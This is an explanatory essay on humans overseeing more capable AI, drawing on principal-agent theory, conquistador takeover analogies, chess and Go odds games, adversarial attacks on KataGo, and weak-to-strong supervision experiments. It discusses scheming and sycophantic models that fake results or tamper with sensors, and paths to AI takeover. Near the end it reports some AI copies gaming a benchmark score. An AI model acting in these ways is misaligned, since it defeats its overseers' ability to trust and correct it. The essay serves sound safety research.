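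The gap between mother and baby also closes over about twenty years, as the child grows up and gradually takes over its own decisions. People expect the gap with AI systems to widen. Another of Hinton's images, a tiger cub that becomes stronger than its owner, fits this expectation better. In Rogelberg (2025), *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, he calls AI a cute cub whose owner should worry unless very sure that the grown tiger won't want to kill them. While the tiger is a cub, the owner is still stronger and has time to act.

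### Hiring someone who knows more

Hinton's claim about mothers concerns large differences in intelligence. When the difference is smaller, the less capable party often stays in charge. Shareholders dismiss managers who understand the business far better than they do, and ministers overrule scientists. Economists study such relationships as principal-agent problems, in which a principal gives a task to an agent with different interests, who knows more or whose effort the principal can't see.

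A small textbook model shows what the principal loses. Suppose that careful work costs an adviser *c* and raises the chance of a good result from *q* to *p*. The client sees only the result and pays a bonus *b* if it is good. The adviser will take care only if *pb* − *c* is at least *qb*, so the client must offer

*b* ≥ *c* / (*p* − *q*).

At the smallest such bonus, the adviser expects to earn *pb* − *c* = *qc* / (*p* − *q*) more than the work costs, a surplus economists call a rent. If care costs $10,000 and raises the chance of success from 50% to 80%, the bonus is $33,333 and the rent is $16,667. If care raises the chance only from 75% to 80%, the bonus is $200,000 and the rent is $150,000.

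The formula does not include the adviser's intelligence. The client's loss depends on how well the result distinguishes careful from careless work. An adviser clever enough to make careless work look successful raises *q* towards *p*, and once the two are equal, no bonus will induce honest work. Extra capability therefore helps the client if the adviser applies it to the task, but seriously harms the client if the adviser uses it to fake the result.

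The economist Robin Hanson drew a mostly optimistic conclusion from this field in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019). He imagined a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs agents to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He thought it far from obvious that the child would do worse on average with smarter agents. In economists' models, agents collect rents, but the principal's losses don't generally grow without limit as agents get smarter.

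Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the same literature in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020) and found that it settles less than Hanson thought. Economists have rarely modelled an agent much more intelligent than the principal. They usually assume that the principal knows what the agent could do, and that somebody enforces the contract. A model with these assumptions leaves out the main danger in Cotra's story, so it can't show whether that danger is small or large.

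### How a patient copes with a surgeon

Patients and investors manage without such calculations. They look at results, get second opinions, and count on experts to fear lawsuits and damage to their reputations. Some of these checks also apply to AI.

A patient can't judge a knee operation but can tell whether the knee works afterwards. People can check much of what AI systems do in the same way, for example by seeing whether a program runs or crashes. Results protect a client if they come soon, depend mainly on the expert's work and are hard to fake. Pension advice does badly on the first two conditions, because the results take thirty years and depend partly on the market. Cotra's Ponzi model gets around the last condition by faking its results. She adds that a Sycophant might tamper with the cameras and sensors that people use to see what is going on. Punishing the tricks that people discover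 might make a model honest, or it might only teach the model to hide them better.

Reputation works less directly on AI systems. A surgeon who botches operations loses patients for the rest of their career. A model has no career, but its developer has a reputation and therefore a motive to fix or withdraw a model that customers distrust. This helps with ordinary failures that customers notice and talk about. It wouldn't restrain a Schemer that behaved perfectly until one decisive betrayal, because the Schemer would have no use for a good reputation afterward.

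Liability has a similar limit. A court can take a doctor's money or licence, but a model owns nothing the court could take. The court can make the developer pay damages instead, which encourages testing. But no developer could pay for a catastrophe that cost tens of trillions of dollars, and damages are a threat only if the courts would still be working afterwards.

Second opinions look more promising, because AI systems are inexpensive to consult. Suppose a client asks two advisers the same yes-or-no question, and each misleads the client 20% of the time. If they fail independently, both mislead the client in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. If they are copies of one model and always fail together, both mislead the client in 20% of cases, so the second opinion doesn't reduce the risk.

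With copies, the client also loses the warning that disagreement provides. Two independent advisers who are each right 80% of the time disagree in 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of cases, and the client then knows to look further. In the other 68% they agree, and their shared answer is wrong about 6% of the time (4/68). Copies always agree, so the client becomes more confident in an answer that is still wrong 20% of the time.

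| How the two advisers fail | Both mislead | They disagree | Wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 4% | 32% | 6% |
| With a correlation of one half | 12% | 16% | 14% |
| Always together | 20% | 0% | 20% |

The middle row uses the general formula for the probability that both advisers mislead, *m*² + *rm*(1 − *m*), where *m* is each adviser's failure rate and *r* is the correlation between their failures. Models from different companies probably fall in this middle case, since their developers train them by similar methods on much of the same text.

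The discussion so far has treated failure as accidental. An adviser who chooses when to mislead can be honest about small matters and lie about important ones, and advisers with a common aim can agree on the same lie. Cotra describes a disagreement about whether people could rely on models to expose each other. Optimists would reward models for reporting each other, so that even Sycophants would help to catch Schemers. Pessimists expect most powerful models to be Schemers, which don't care about approval. They think that once such models were collectively stronger than people, the models would gain more from cooperating with each other than from helping people control them. Experiments with AI overseers have begun to test parts of the optimists' plan.

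### Three conquests by small forces

Conquerors start with much less than a dishonest surgeon or chief executive, who is already trusted. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three campaigns of the early sixteenth century in which small European forces overcame far larger societies. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the research group AI Impacts, was answering people who thought an AI system would need godlike powers to take over the world, because it would have to be stronger than everyone else combined.

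| Commander | Dates | European force | Opponents | What else helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | Landed April 1519, final assault May 1521 | About 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons at landing | Aztec empire of several million people | 80,000 to 200,000 allied warriors by the end; smallpox |
| Francisco Pizarro | Arrived 1532, Spanish dominance complete 1572 | 168 soldiers at first | Inca empire, much bigger than the Aztec | Civil war, an epidemic, alliances with Inca generals |
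| Afonso de Albuquerque | 1506 to 1513 | Usually about 1,000 soldiers | States around the Indian Ocean, some with more cannon | Local allies, better ships, support from home |

Cortés took the Aztec emperor hostage in his own palace and ruled the capital, Tenochtitlan, through him. When a Spanish force twice the size of Cortés's landed to arrest him, he defeated it and enlisted the survivors. The city then rose against the Spaniards, who fought their way out with heavy losses, and Cortés returned the next year with an army of the Aztecs' local enemies. Pizarro, who could learn from Cortés, promised the Inca emperor peace, ambushed him at their meeting and gave orders through him for months before murdering him. Afonso had the narrower aim of controlling the ports that governed trade in the Indian Ocean, and he had carried out his plan by 1513.

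Kokotajlo attributes Cortés's conquest of Mexico to a combination of better technology and better strategy and diplomacy. He doubts that the weapons alone were enough. If Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and left, they probably wouldn't have conquered Mexico. The Spaniards were good at judging when they could break their word and which local grievances they could exploit. They also had experience of conquering strangers, while their opponents had never faced such conquerors.

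Kokotajlo, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, calls takeover a diplomatic process in which a small force wins a fight, gains allies as a result, and uses them in the next fight. He suggests that an AI takeover might start as a conflict between people with AI advisers and people without them. The side with advisers would win, then discover that the advisers were in charge.

### Disease, allies and selected cases

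Critics replied that Kokotajlo had left out the main cause, disease. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor and most of his court around 1526, and then his heir. These deaths set off the civil war that was ending when Pizarro arrived. In Mexico, smallpox wrecked the Aztec army's chain of command before the final assault. Africans had immunity to the diseases that devastated the Americas, and Europeans didn't conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century.

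Kokotajlo answered that Afonso had no help from disease, and that Cortés had held the emperor hostage and found important allies before smallpox reached the Aztecs. He also argued that if the invaders faced an opponent ten thousand times their size, an epidemic that removed 90% of its strength would still leave it a thousand times their size. His critics rejected this calculation because a state that loses most of its people and commanders may stop functioning. Kokotajlo first added a caveat to his conclusion, "In times of chaos & disruption, at least", but withdrew the caveat after reading three long history books.

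He should probably have kept it. Before smallpox arrived, Cortés had taken Tenochtitlan's ruler hostage and then lost the city. Of the three, only Afonso succeeded without the help of an epidemic, and he took ports rather than whole empires, with warships that nothing else in the region could match. None of the three cases shows a tiny force with a slight advantage bringing down a healthy empire.

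The advantage may not have been slight, either. One military historian thinks that Native American armies were thousands of years behind those of Europe and Asia in technology, and that steel, horses or disciplined formations would each have given an invader an overwhelming advantage. Kokotajlo replies that many Spaniards gave up their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Kokotajlo adds that the Aztecs came close to wiping the Spaniards out several times, which would have been unlikely if the Spaniards had had an overwhelming advantage.

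Local allies matter more to the comparison. At the final assault, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 allied warriors against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztecs. Two local armies of perhaps similar size were fighting, one with Spanish help. The allies had good reasons to want the Aztecs gone, and the Spaniards later broke their treaties with these allies. Kokotajlo counts the alliances in favour of his argument, since winning them was the conquistadors' great skill. That is fair, but it makes the cases much stronger evidence about what a small, capable party can do to a divided society than about what it can do to a united one.

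Kokotajlo may also have picked cases that fit his argument. He points out that all three commanders came from the same small region within about thirty years, and that the two biggest empires in the Americas both fell. He had not heard of Afonso when he began writing, but he predicted from the other two cases that a third would exist, and then found one. That is some evidence for his view, but anyone who searches for successful conquerors will find some. When a listener at his talk asked about failures, he mentioned perhaps a dozen parties that had wandered around the Americas and mostly starved, and guessed that some attempts on India had failed too. Estimating how often a modest advantage is enough would require counting those expeditions as well.

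Kokotajlo concludes only that a takeover by a small AI in mildly favourable circumstances is less implausible than people sometimes think, and the three cases support that conclusion.

### A lead of a few months

Kokotajlo also asked how far ahead in technology one group would have to be to dominate all the others. He first argued that a lead between 0.3 and 3 years might be enough. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) gives an improved version of the argument and then explains what is wrong with it. "DSA" stands for decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough for complete world domination.

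He assumes a gradual takeoff, like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster. He thinks a thirty-year lead was enough to dominate during and after the Industrial Revolution. If the necessary lead shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up, it becomes three years if progress is ten times faster, and less than four months if it is a hundred times faster. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology today.

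The leader would also have to keep its lead for several years of takeoff, and Kokotajlo found his mistake in this part of the argument. Suppose the leader has 300 useful ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 a year, so the lead is three years. If the rival starts to progress ten times faster, it gains 1,000 ideas a year, and a lead of 300 ideas lasts less than four months.

A leader that relied entirely on its own discoveries could keep its three-year lead, because it would be speeding up as well. Kokotajlo compares the two projects to identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart and stay three seconds apart as they accelerate. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the projects are like cars pushed equally by a strong wind, and the lead in time shrinks. Keeping a three-year lead through the takeoff would then be almost as hard as extending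 a three-year lead to thirty years during the twentieth century. Kokotajlo still thinks one company could dominate if, for example, it did 30% of the relevant research itself.

This correction is reassuring about rivals who all have AI systems working for them. It is less reassuring about people who have to judge those systems without AI help, because faster research doesn't speed up their assessments. If a regulator takes three months to assess a new system and progress becomes ten times faster, developers will make as much progress during the assessment as they used to make in thirty months.

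### Strength in numbers

Holden Karnofsky, whose blog published Cotra's essay, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems no smarter than people could defeat humanity by numbers alone. Training an advanced model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. He estimated that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

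A calculation with round numbers gives an estimate of this size. If training takes 10^30 operations and running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second, a copy uses about 3 × 10^21 operations in a year, so the computation used for training could run roughly 300 million copies for a year. Both inputs are very uncertain. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power, there would be 30 million copies, which is still the population of a medium-sized country. Karnofsky expects such a population to be able to make money, recruit human allies and acquire computers that people couldn't easily switch off.

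A large population isn't enough to conquer the world. India has more than 1.4 billion people and hasn't done it, because other countries would resist and Indians want many different things. Copies of one model might all pursue the same goal, which would make them dangerous as a group, though the same similarity makes them useless as second opinions. They would also start out on hardware that people own and supply with electricity. The argument therefore works only if the copies can coordinate and gain their own hardware or human allies before their owners notice. Their coordination wouldn't have to be perfect. The Spanish conquered the Inca Empire even though Pizarro fought a civil war against other Spaniards during the conquest.

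In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Karnofsky uses Cotra's analogy of the heir, but he doesn't think AI systems would stay at the human level and warns that they might collectively become vastly more capable than people. He compares preparing for that to planning for first contact with extraterrestrials, and adds that the comparison barely feels like an analogy.

### Similar gaps, different outcomes

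Hanson's child monarch has real counterparts. Henry III of England became king in 1216, at nine, while a French prince held much of the country. His regent, William Marshal, defeated the invaders and kept the throne for him. Edward V became king in 1483, at twelve. His uncle Richard, who was supposed to protect him, took the crown within three months, and Edward disappeared.

Edward was the older boy, so the difference in ability doesn't explain why he fared worse. Marshal, unlike Richard, was loyal, and he governed alongside a papal legate who had his own reasons to keep Henry on the throne. A boy of twelve could not have seen through his uncle. Other adults could have, but before taking the throne Richard arrested or executed the nobles who might have stopped him. AI systems that check each other would give people this kind of protection only if no single system could disable or win over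 the rest.

Divisions among the weaker side helped Cortés conquer Mexico. Each people that joined him against the Aztecs had a sensible reason, but together they handed the country to someone who later betrayed them. Competing companies and governments could have equally sensible reasons to rely on an AI system that none of them fully trusts. A system with such allies would need a much smaller lead in capability than one facing everybody at once.

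The Incas learned from their defeats how to fight Spanish cavalry, but too late to save their empire. Their soldiers had never faced cavalry before 1532, and small groups of horsemen routed thousands of them. Manco Inca, a puppet ruler who escaped and rebelled, later wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. By then the Spaniards held the capital and had local allies, and he couldn't retake the city before his own followers began to lose heart. Cotra's pessimists expect people to have similarly little time to adapt to AI, with only a couple of years between the first true Schemers and models powerful enough to decide humanity's long-run future. With a decade in between, people would have far more chances to catch a Schemer while they could still retrain it or shut it down.

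## Chess and Go: what a skill gap is worth in resources

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, has compared humanity fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing chess against a grandmaster. On this view, the amateur can't expect to win, so there is little point in debating exactly how the AI would win. But an amateur and a grandmaster normally start with the same pieces, while humanity would start with nearly all the money, factories, weapons and power stations. Chess players can represent such an advantage with odds, an old practice in which the stronger player starts without one or more pieces.

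People have played over a million games against chess engines that start with less material, so we can estimate how much extra material makes up for a given gap in skill. This is harder to estimate from the conquests of Mexico and Peru, because each happened only once and smallpox and civil war also affected the outcome.

### An amateur with an extra queen

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tested Miles's comparison by playing Stockfish 14, one of the strongest chess engines. titotal was rated about 1,100 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, and Stockfish about 3,549. The best human player, Magnus Carlsen, was rated 2,853. With equal pieces, the Elo formula gives titotal an expected score of about one in 1.3 million.

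| Stockfish starts without | Games | titotal's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A queen | 10 | about 90% |
| Two bishops | 4 | 50% |
| A rook | about 50 | about 2% |

titotal's method was to avoid big mistakes and trade pieces at every chance. Players conventionally count a knight or bishop as 3 points, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, so with queen odds titotal began with 39 points against 30. After both sides had traded all their bishops and knights, the count was 27 to 18, and an advantage of 30% had become one of 50%. Stockfish also had fewer pieces left to set traps with. To score 90% against Stockfish with equal pieces, a player would need a rating of about 3,930, so the queen was worth some 2,800 Elo points to titotal.

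The rook helped much less than its nominal value suggests, because it sits in a corner until late in the game. By the time titotal could use it, Stockfish had usually won back most of the material.

The experiment refutes the claim that a much weaker player can never expect to win. titotal argues that there is always some imbalance of resources that intelligence can't overcome, and that a rogue AI might face one if people caught it while it still relied on them for electricity and computers. titotal also admits that the games don't show what advantage would be equivalent to a queen in such a conflict.

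Resources are also worth less to people who can't use them well. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a player just below grandmaster level, about 600 to a club player rated 1,800, and perhaps 50 to a typical eight-year-old, who will probably lose a piece by accident. As a child, titotal started with an extra queen and still lost to their father, a much stronger player. By the same reasoning, a country's armies and power stations would give it less protection against an AI system if its government didn't understand what was happening.

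### Engines trained to play against people

Several readers objected that Stockfish was the wrong opponent. An ordinary engine chooses its moves as if its opponent will find the best replies. When it is a queen down, every move loses against perfect play, so its evaluation gives little preference to moves that would probably make an amateur blunder. A human grandmaster in the same position would keep the game complicated and set traps.

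The developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, have since built versions that do this. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) describes two matches at knight odds against grandmasters with almost identical ratings. In March 2024 David Navara beat an early version by six wins to two, with two draws. In December Awonder Liang played a version with a network trained specially for odds games, winning one game, losing six and drawing seven. One match each is a small sample, but later games showed the same trend.

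*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) describes a method that brought a further improvement. Leela chooses a move by exploring a tree of possible continuations, mostly the moves that have looked best so far for either side. The longer it searches, the closer the predicted replies come to perfect play. Joshi's method changes the search only for the opponent's moves. It runs the ordinary search until it has visited a position a set number of times, and from then on picks replies at random, in the proportions in which it had tried them up to that point.

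Suppose the limit is 100 visits, and 70 of them went to a natural-looking capture that is a mistake. The search will keep giving that move a 70% chance, even after deeper analysis shows that it is bad, and can look far ahead for the best way to punish it.

Joshi compared the two methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
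|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, more computing eventually made the engine's results worse, because the search assumed an opponent far stronger than the real one. Joshi reports that search-contempt gained the Leela bots about 150 Elo points against people online, enough to raise a bot's expected score in an even match from 50% to about 70%. The gain comes from better predicting a fallible opponent, so a general rating can understate a system's lead over people.

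Even the best human players now struggle in fast games when the engine gives large odds, meaning it starts without a piece such as a knight or rook. Kaufman, who helps run the odds bots, reports three matches between Leela and Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025). Nakamura drew at queen odds in bullet, the fastest form of the game. In blitz, with three minutes for the game plus two seconds a move, he lost 14–2 at knight odds and 9.5–4.5 at rook odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that Leela won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9 in rook-odds blitz against grandmasters from the world's top 50, whose ratings averaged 2,714.

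The best engines are rated around 800 points above those grandmasters, about as far as a grandmaster is above a good club player. The comparison is rough because engines get their ratings mostly by playing each other. That gap would be moderate between people, yet an extra rook didn't make up for it in blitz.

In early 2026 the Leela Chess Zero project offered $300 to the first strong titled player to achieve a positive score over 30 consecutive games against a bot that gave up its queen in return for a knight. According to the project's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), the bot scored over 86% in the first 300 games, so the organisers added a second per move. Masters and grandmasters then played more than 400 games at the slower speed before Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is above 2,700, won the prize with a total of 20–14. The runner-up lost 32–25, and nobody else came close.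 The organisers then set a challenge at odds of two knights.

About ten years earlier, an ordinary grandmaster could break even against the best engine at knight odds in blitz. By late 2025, a player needed to be close to international master, the title below grandmaster, to break even with an extra queen. titotal, rated 1,100, would have had little chance at that speed. The handicap that was enough against Stockfish therefore depended on how little its developers had done to exploit weak opponents.

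### What extra thinking time is worth

The Jerusalem event tested whether people do better at rook odds when they have more time to think. On 29 November 2025, 19 players competed at a chess club for prize money, each with 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. Leela still moved at blitz speed, on a home computer that ran up to 12 games at once. In 31 games at rook odds, it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. The humans' average rating was 2,166, so this score gives Leela a performance rating of 2,321, just above the level required for the FIDE master title.

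The people who won had to play almost perfectly. Lichess, the website that hosted the games, scores the accuracy of each player's moves. No human won with a score below 97%, and some lost with 92%.

The bot's performance rating in blitz was 2,909, or 588 points higher. The organisers round this to 600 and treat it as the value of the extra thinking time. In a 60-move game, a player has about five minutes in blitz and two hours at the Jerusalem speed, which is 24 times as long. If the organisers are right, each doubling of thinking time was worth about 130 points, and the full increase was worth four times what search-contempt added.

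The estimate is probably too high. The two samples had different opponents, and 12 of the 17 rook-odds players in Jerusalem were between 12 and 23 years old, an age at which ratings often lag behind ability. If they were stronger than their ratings, Leela's performance was better than 2,321 and the gain from time was smaller. However, Kaufman guesses in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* that ten minutes plus five seconds a move would make Nakamura an even match at knight odds. To go from 14–2 to even, he would have to gain 338 points from three times the thinking time, while 130 points per doubling would give only about 200.

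The direction of the effect is clearer than its size. In *Queen for Knight challenge*, Kaufman (2026) also expects the bots' ratings to be several hundred points lower in long games. He runs the challenges as blitz because cheating is harder to detect in long games and titled players won't play them for small prizes.

These are the resulting estimates of how good a person has to be for an even match with Leela:

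| Handicap | Rating needed in blitz | Rating needed in long games |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | above the level for rook odds | about 2,600 |
| Rook | about 2,900 | about 2,400 |
| Queen for a knight | about 2,600 | no estimate |
| Queen | close to international master | no estimate |

A chess engine has to wait for its opponent to move, but AI systems that act in the world don't have to wait for people. People who wanted two hours to think would have to arrange for that time in advance, for example by requiring approval before a system takes certain actions.

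### Finding a weakness by playing again

Xiong had a losing record on his first day of the challenge. He credited his later success partly to many earlier games against the queen-odds bot. A player can try the same idea repeatedly, since the bot's network doesn't learn from one game to the next.

*Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* describes how the Lichess user ArnieChipmunk beat the Leela bot when it started without a knight. He had noticed that the bot follows standard openings even when they lead to sharp positions, where the missing knight matters most. He had written an article about the Philidor Countergambit, an eighteenth-century opening with a terrible reputation, and he waited for a chance to play it. The bot went into a line with a rook sacrifice that Paul Morphy had devised around 1858. ArnieChipmunk lost his first few attempts and then won, though he needed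 dozens of moves to finish even when he was three pawns up in the endgame.

Drawing against Leela is easier than beating it. When Leela is far behind, it will usually accept a draw by repetition, and a forum member who replied to Kaufman posted three such draws at rook odds. He blocked the position with pawns and moved his king back and forth between two squares, for more than a hundred moves in the longest game. If people only needed to contain an AI system, the equivalent of a draw might be enough.

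### A flaw in superhuman Go programs

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go engine, by finding its weaknesses. The program played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and could query the copy to predict its replies. It first learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. The researchers blocked this tactic and trained again.

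In the second, more serious attack, the attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won 97% of games against KataGo at a clearly superhuman setting, and 72% even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

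The attacking program beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, who themselves lose to KataGo. No set of Elo ratings could describe all three results.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the program's games and learned to carry out the attack himself. He won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a human professional beat anyone. Other people then used the attack against several more leading Go programs.

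Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw in more than three years of ordinary use. A search designed to find failures revealed it. That search required unlimited access to a copy of the system, which KataGo's developers allow but the operator of a dangerous system might not.

Fixing the flaw was harder than finding it. From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023 the original attack had almost stopped working, but after more training against the updated network, the attacking program was winning again, in 47% of games.

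Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence further and tried two others:

| Defence | Result against newly trained attackers |
|---|---|
| More training on ring positions, up to May 2024 | Attacker won 56% of games, with KataGo searching 65,536 positions per move |
| Nine rounds of alternately training attacker and defender | One attacker won 81% at 512 positions per move, but only 4% at 4,096; another won 42% at 65,536 |
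| A different type of neural network | Attacker won 78% at 65,536 positions per move |

Most of the successful attacks were variants of the ring. Tseng and colleagues also found a new one, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. The defences increased the resources an attack required, and they found that protecting a program against any single fixed attack took few resources. But the protection didn't work against attacks that differed in ways a person would barely notice.

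KataGo's developer knew exactly what the failure looked like and could reproduce it at will, and the program did not resist correction. Although people can explain the defence to a novice, more than a year of training on examples still hadn't removed the flaw. Feedback good enough to identify a failure may therefore not be enough to correct it.

Such flaws could help people stop a hostile AI system that is much more capable than they are. The flaws would be just as useful to an AI system trying to fool another that people had assigned to supervise it.

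### Strong engines with weak partners

People can also work with an engine. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. Kasparov (2017) recalled that it examined 200 million positions a second while he managed two or three, yet they competed on equal terms. Because their strengths are so different, a human and an engine might be expected to do well as a team, and such teams did do well for some years.

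From 2005 to 2008, a series of "freestyle" tournaments allowed any combination of people and computers, including engines with no human help. According to the online history *The Rise and Fall*, three of the four finalists in the first event were teams led by grandmasters with powerful hardware. The winners were the fourth team, a pair of amateurs from New Hampshire. No engine playing alone reached the last four. The amateurs were weaker chess players than the grandmasters, so unless they won by luck, they were better at using their computers.

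People could therefore still improve the play of chess engines at least eight years after Deep Blue's victory. It is less clear when that stopped being true. Engines have become much stronger since then, and a person who overruled one today would usually be wrong.

A strong engine may not be a good partner for a weak player. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) studied two kinds of team chess. In the first, a coin toss before every move decides whether the strong or the weak partner makes it. In the second, the strong partner names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak partner chooses the move. The weak partner was Maia, a program trained to imitate human players rated 1,100 on Lichess.

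Hamade and colleagues built strong partners that accounted for Maia's likely mistakes and set them against teams led by a small version of Leela. In the coin-toss game, the best partner looked two moves ahead and averaged over who might make each move. Its team scored 66.5%, although the partner itself scored only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess. Another partner, which searched ahead using Maia's own evaluations of positions, scored about 60% with its team in the piece-naming game but 0.5% one-on-one against Leela.

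The adapted partners played somewhat weaker moves to steer the game into positions that their weak teammate could handle, or that would confuse the weak player on the other team. Search-contempt also relies on a model of human error, but uses it only to set traps. A system that predicts people's mistakes well could use that knowledge to help its users or to deceive them.

The results depended on knowing the partner. With imitations of 23 individual human players, the typical score fell to 53%. One kind of adapted engine failed completely with a partner as weak as Maia that made different mistakes. All the weak partners were programs, so the method is still untested with real people. If it works with them, developers who want people to be able to take over from an AI system may have to train for that explicitly and accept somewhat worse performance.

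### What a board game leaves out

Kasparov warns that chess has strict rules and a clear goal, while business and education have neither. A chess engine can't invent a new kind of piece, but a capable AI system might develop technology that its opponents had never considered. People could change the rules too, for example by cutting the power. An engine that starts without its queen also can't buy another, whereas an AI system could add to its resources during the contest, so its initial handicap might not last.

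In chess, both players see the whole board and know that a game has started. One reader of titotal's post objected that a hostile AI wouldn't announce itself when it was weakest. titotal's hopeful case requires people to catch the system early, and catching it would be a contest of skill in which extra resources might not help. Chess pieces also never change sides. Cortés won with an army of mostly local allies, so each side's starting resources would have been a poor guide to the outcome.

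Finally, everyone who beat a stronger program could lose games first without lasting harm. titotal played about 50 games at rook odds for a single win, and the attack on KataGo was developed through a long series of training games. If people failed the first time an AI system could cause an irrecoverable catastrophe, they could not try again. Even titotal's 90% win rate at queen odds would be poor protection if people had to win every game, since the chance of winning ten in a row at that rate is 35%.

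## Experiments in which weaker judges supervise stronger systems

People who work with capable AI systems mostly have to check the systems' output rather than compete with them. To find out how large a capability gap a checker can manage, researchers create one by pairing a weak AI model with a strong one, hiding the evidence from the judge, or recruiting judges who don't know the subject. The weaker side then supervises the stronger, and the researchers compare the outcome with answers they already have.

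Researchers need to know the correct answers in these experiments to tell whether the supervision worked. This limits the experiments to questions that somebody has already settled, such as exam questions, puzzles and programming tasks with automatic tests. People will most need help with questions that have no answer key, such as whether a long research plan is sound, and a method that works on exam questions may fail on these.

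### Sandwiching

In 2021 Cotra proposed an experimental design called sandwiching, in which a model's ability lies between those of two groups of people. Non-experts supervise the model and try to get good work out of it, and experts, who know more than the model, grade the results. For example, a model might know more medicine than most patients but less than doctors. If patients can use it to produce advice that doctors approve of, they have successfully supervised a system that knows more than they do.

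*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment of this type. Participants answered difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable language model, and the researchers used an answer key in place of the experts. The participants did substantially better than the model alone and better than they did without it.

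The participants beat the model, so they must have contributed something, such as common sense or a suspicion that an answer was wrong. They could do this because the gap was moderate and uneven. The full design also needs experts who are better than the model, and they become harder to find as models improve. Later experiments have mostly shifted the whole comparison to lower levels of capability, using a weak model in place of people.

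### A weak teacher and a strong student

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI used a small model to stand in for the human supervisor and a large one to stand in for the superhuman system. They trained the small model on correct answers, then had it label new examples, which it did with many mistakes. They trained the large model on these labels, and trained another copy of it on correct answers to see the best it could do.

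These steps produce three scores: the teacher's, the student's, and the ceiling that the large model reaches with correct answers. Burns and colleagues combined them into the share of the performance gap that weak supervision recovers:

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, weak supervision has recovered half the gap. It would have recovered none of the gap if the student had scored 60%, the same as its teacher.

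A large student model has already learned a great deal from reading text, so it may need its teacher's labels only to find out which task people want it to do. In that case, it can do the task better than its teacher, even though training rewards it for copying the teacher's labels, including the mistakes.

Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. On 22 sets of language questions, covering subjects such as ethics and common sense, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap between the weaker model's performance and its own performance when trained on correct labels. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers changed the training to encourage confident predictions. The results were much worse when the stronger model had to learn which chatbot answers people prefer. Because companies rely on that task to train their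 chatbots, the researchers concluded that current training on human feedback would probably work poorly for superhuman models without improvement.

They also gave two reasons why supervising superhuman systems may be harder. GPT-4 had no special knowledge of how a tiny model errs, whereas a superhuman system would know human errors very well and might learn to reproduce them, like Cotra's Sycophants. GPT-4 had also read many examples of people doing these tasks well, which made the right behaviour easy to bring out, but no such examples exist for tasks that no human can do.

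A theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), traces the main limits to the quality of the teacher and to training the student too long on the teacher's labels. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, the student outperforms the teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. A student that agrees with its teacher on everything can't outperform it, and further training on the same labels pushes the student towards agreement.

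Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an attempt to have AI systems improve the method. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four of the best existing techniques and recovered 23% of the gap between two small open models. Nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, sharing their findings on a forum, and recovered 97%. The work cost about $18,000.

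The improvement only partly carried over to other settings. The copies had developed their best method on chat tasks. That method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics but only 47% on programming. It made no statistically significant difference when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model. The copies' second-best method made results on programming worse. Some copies also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, and the researchers disqualified those entries.

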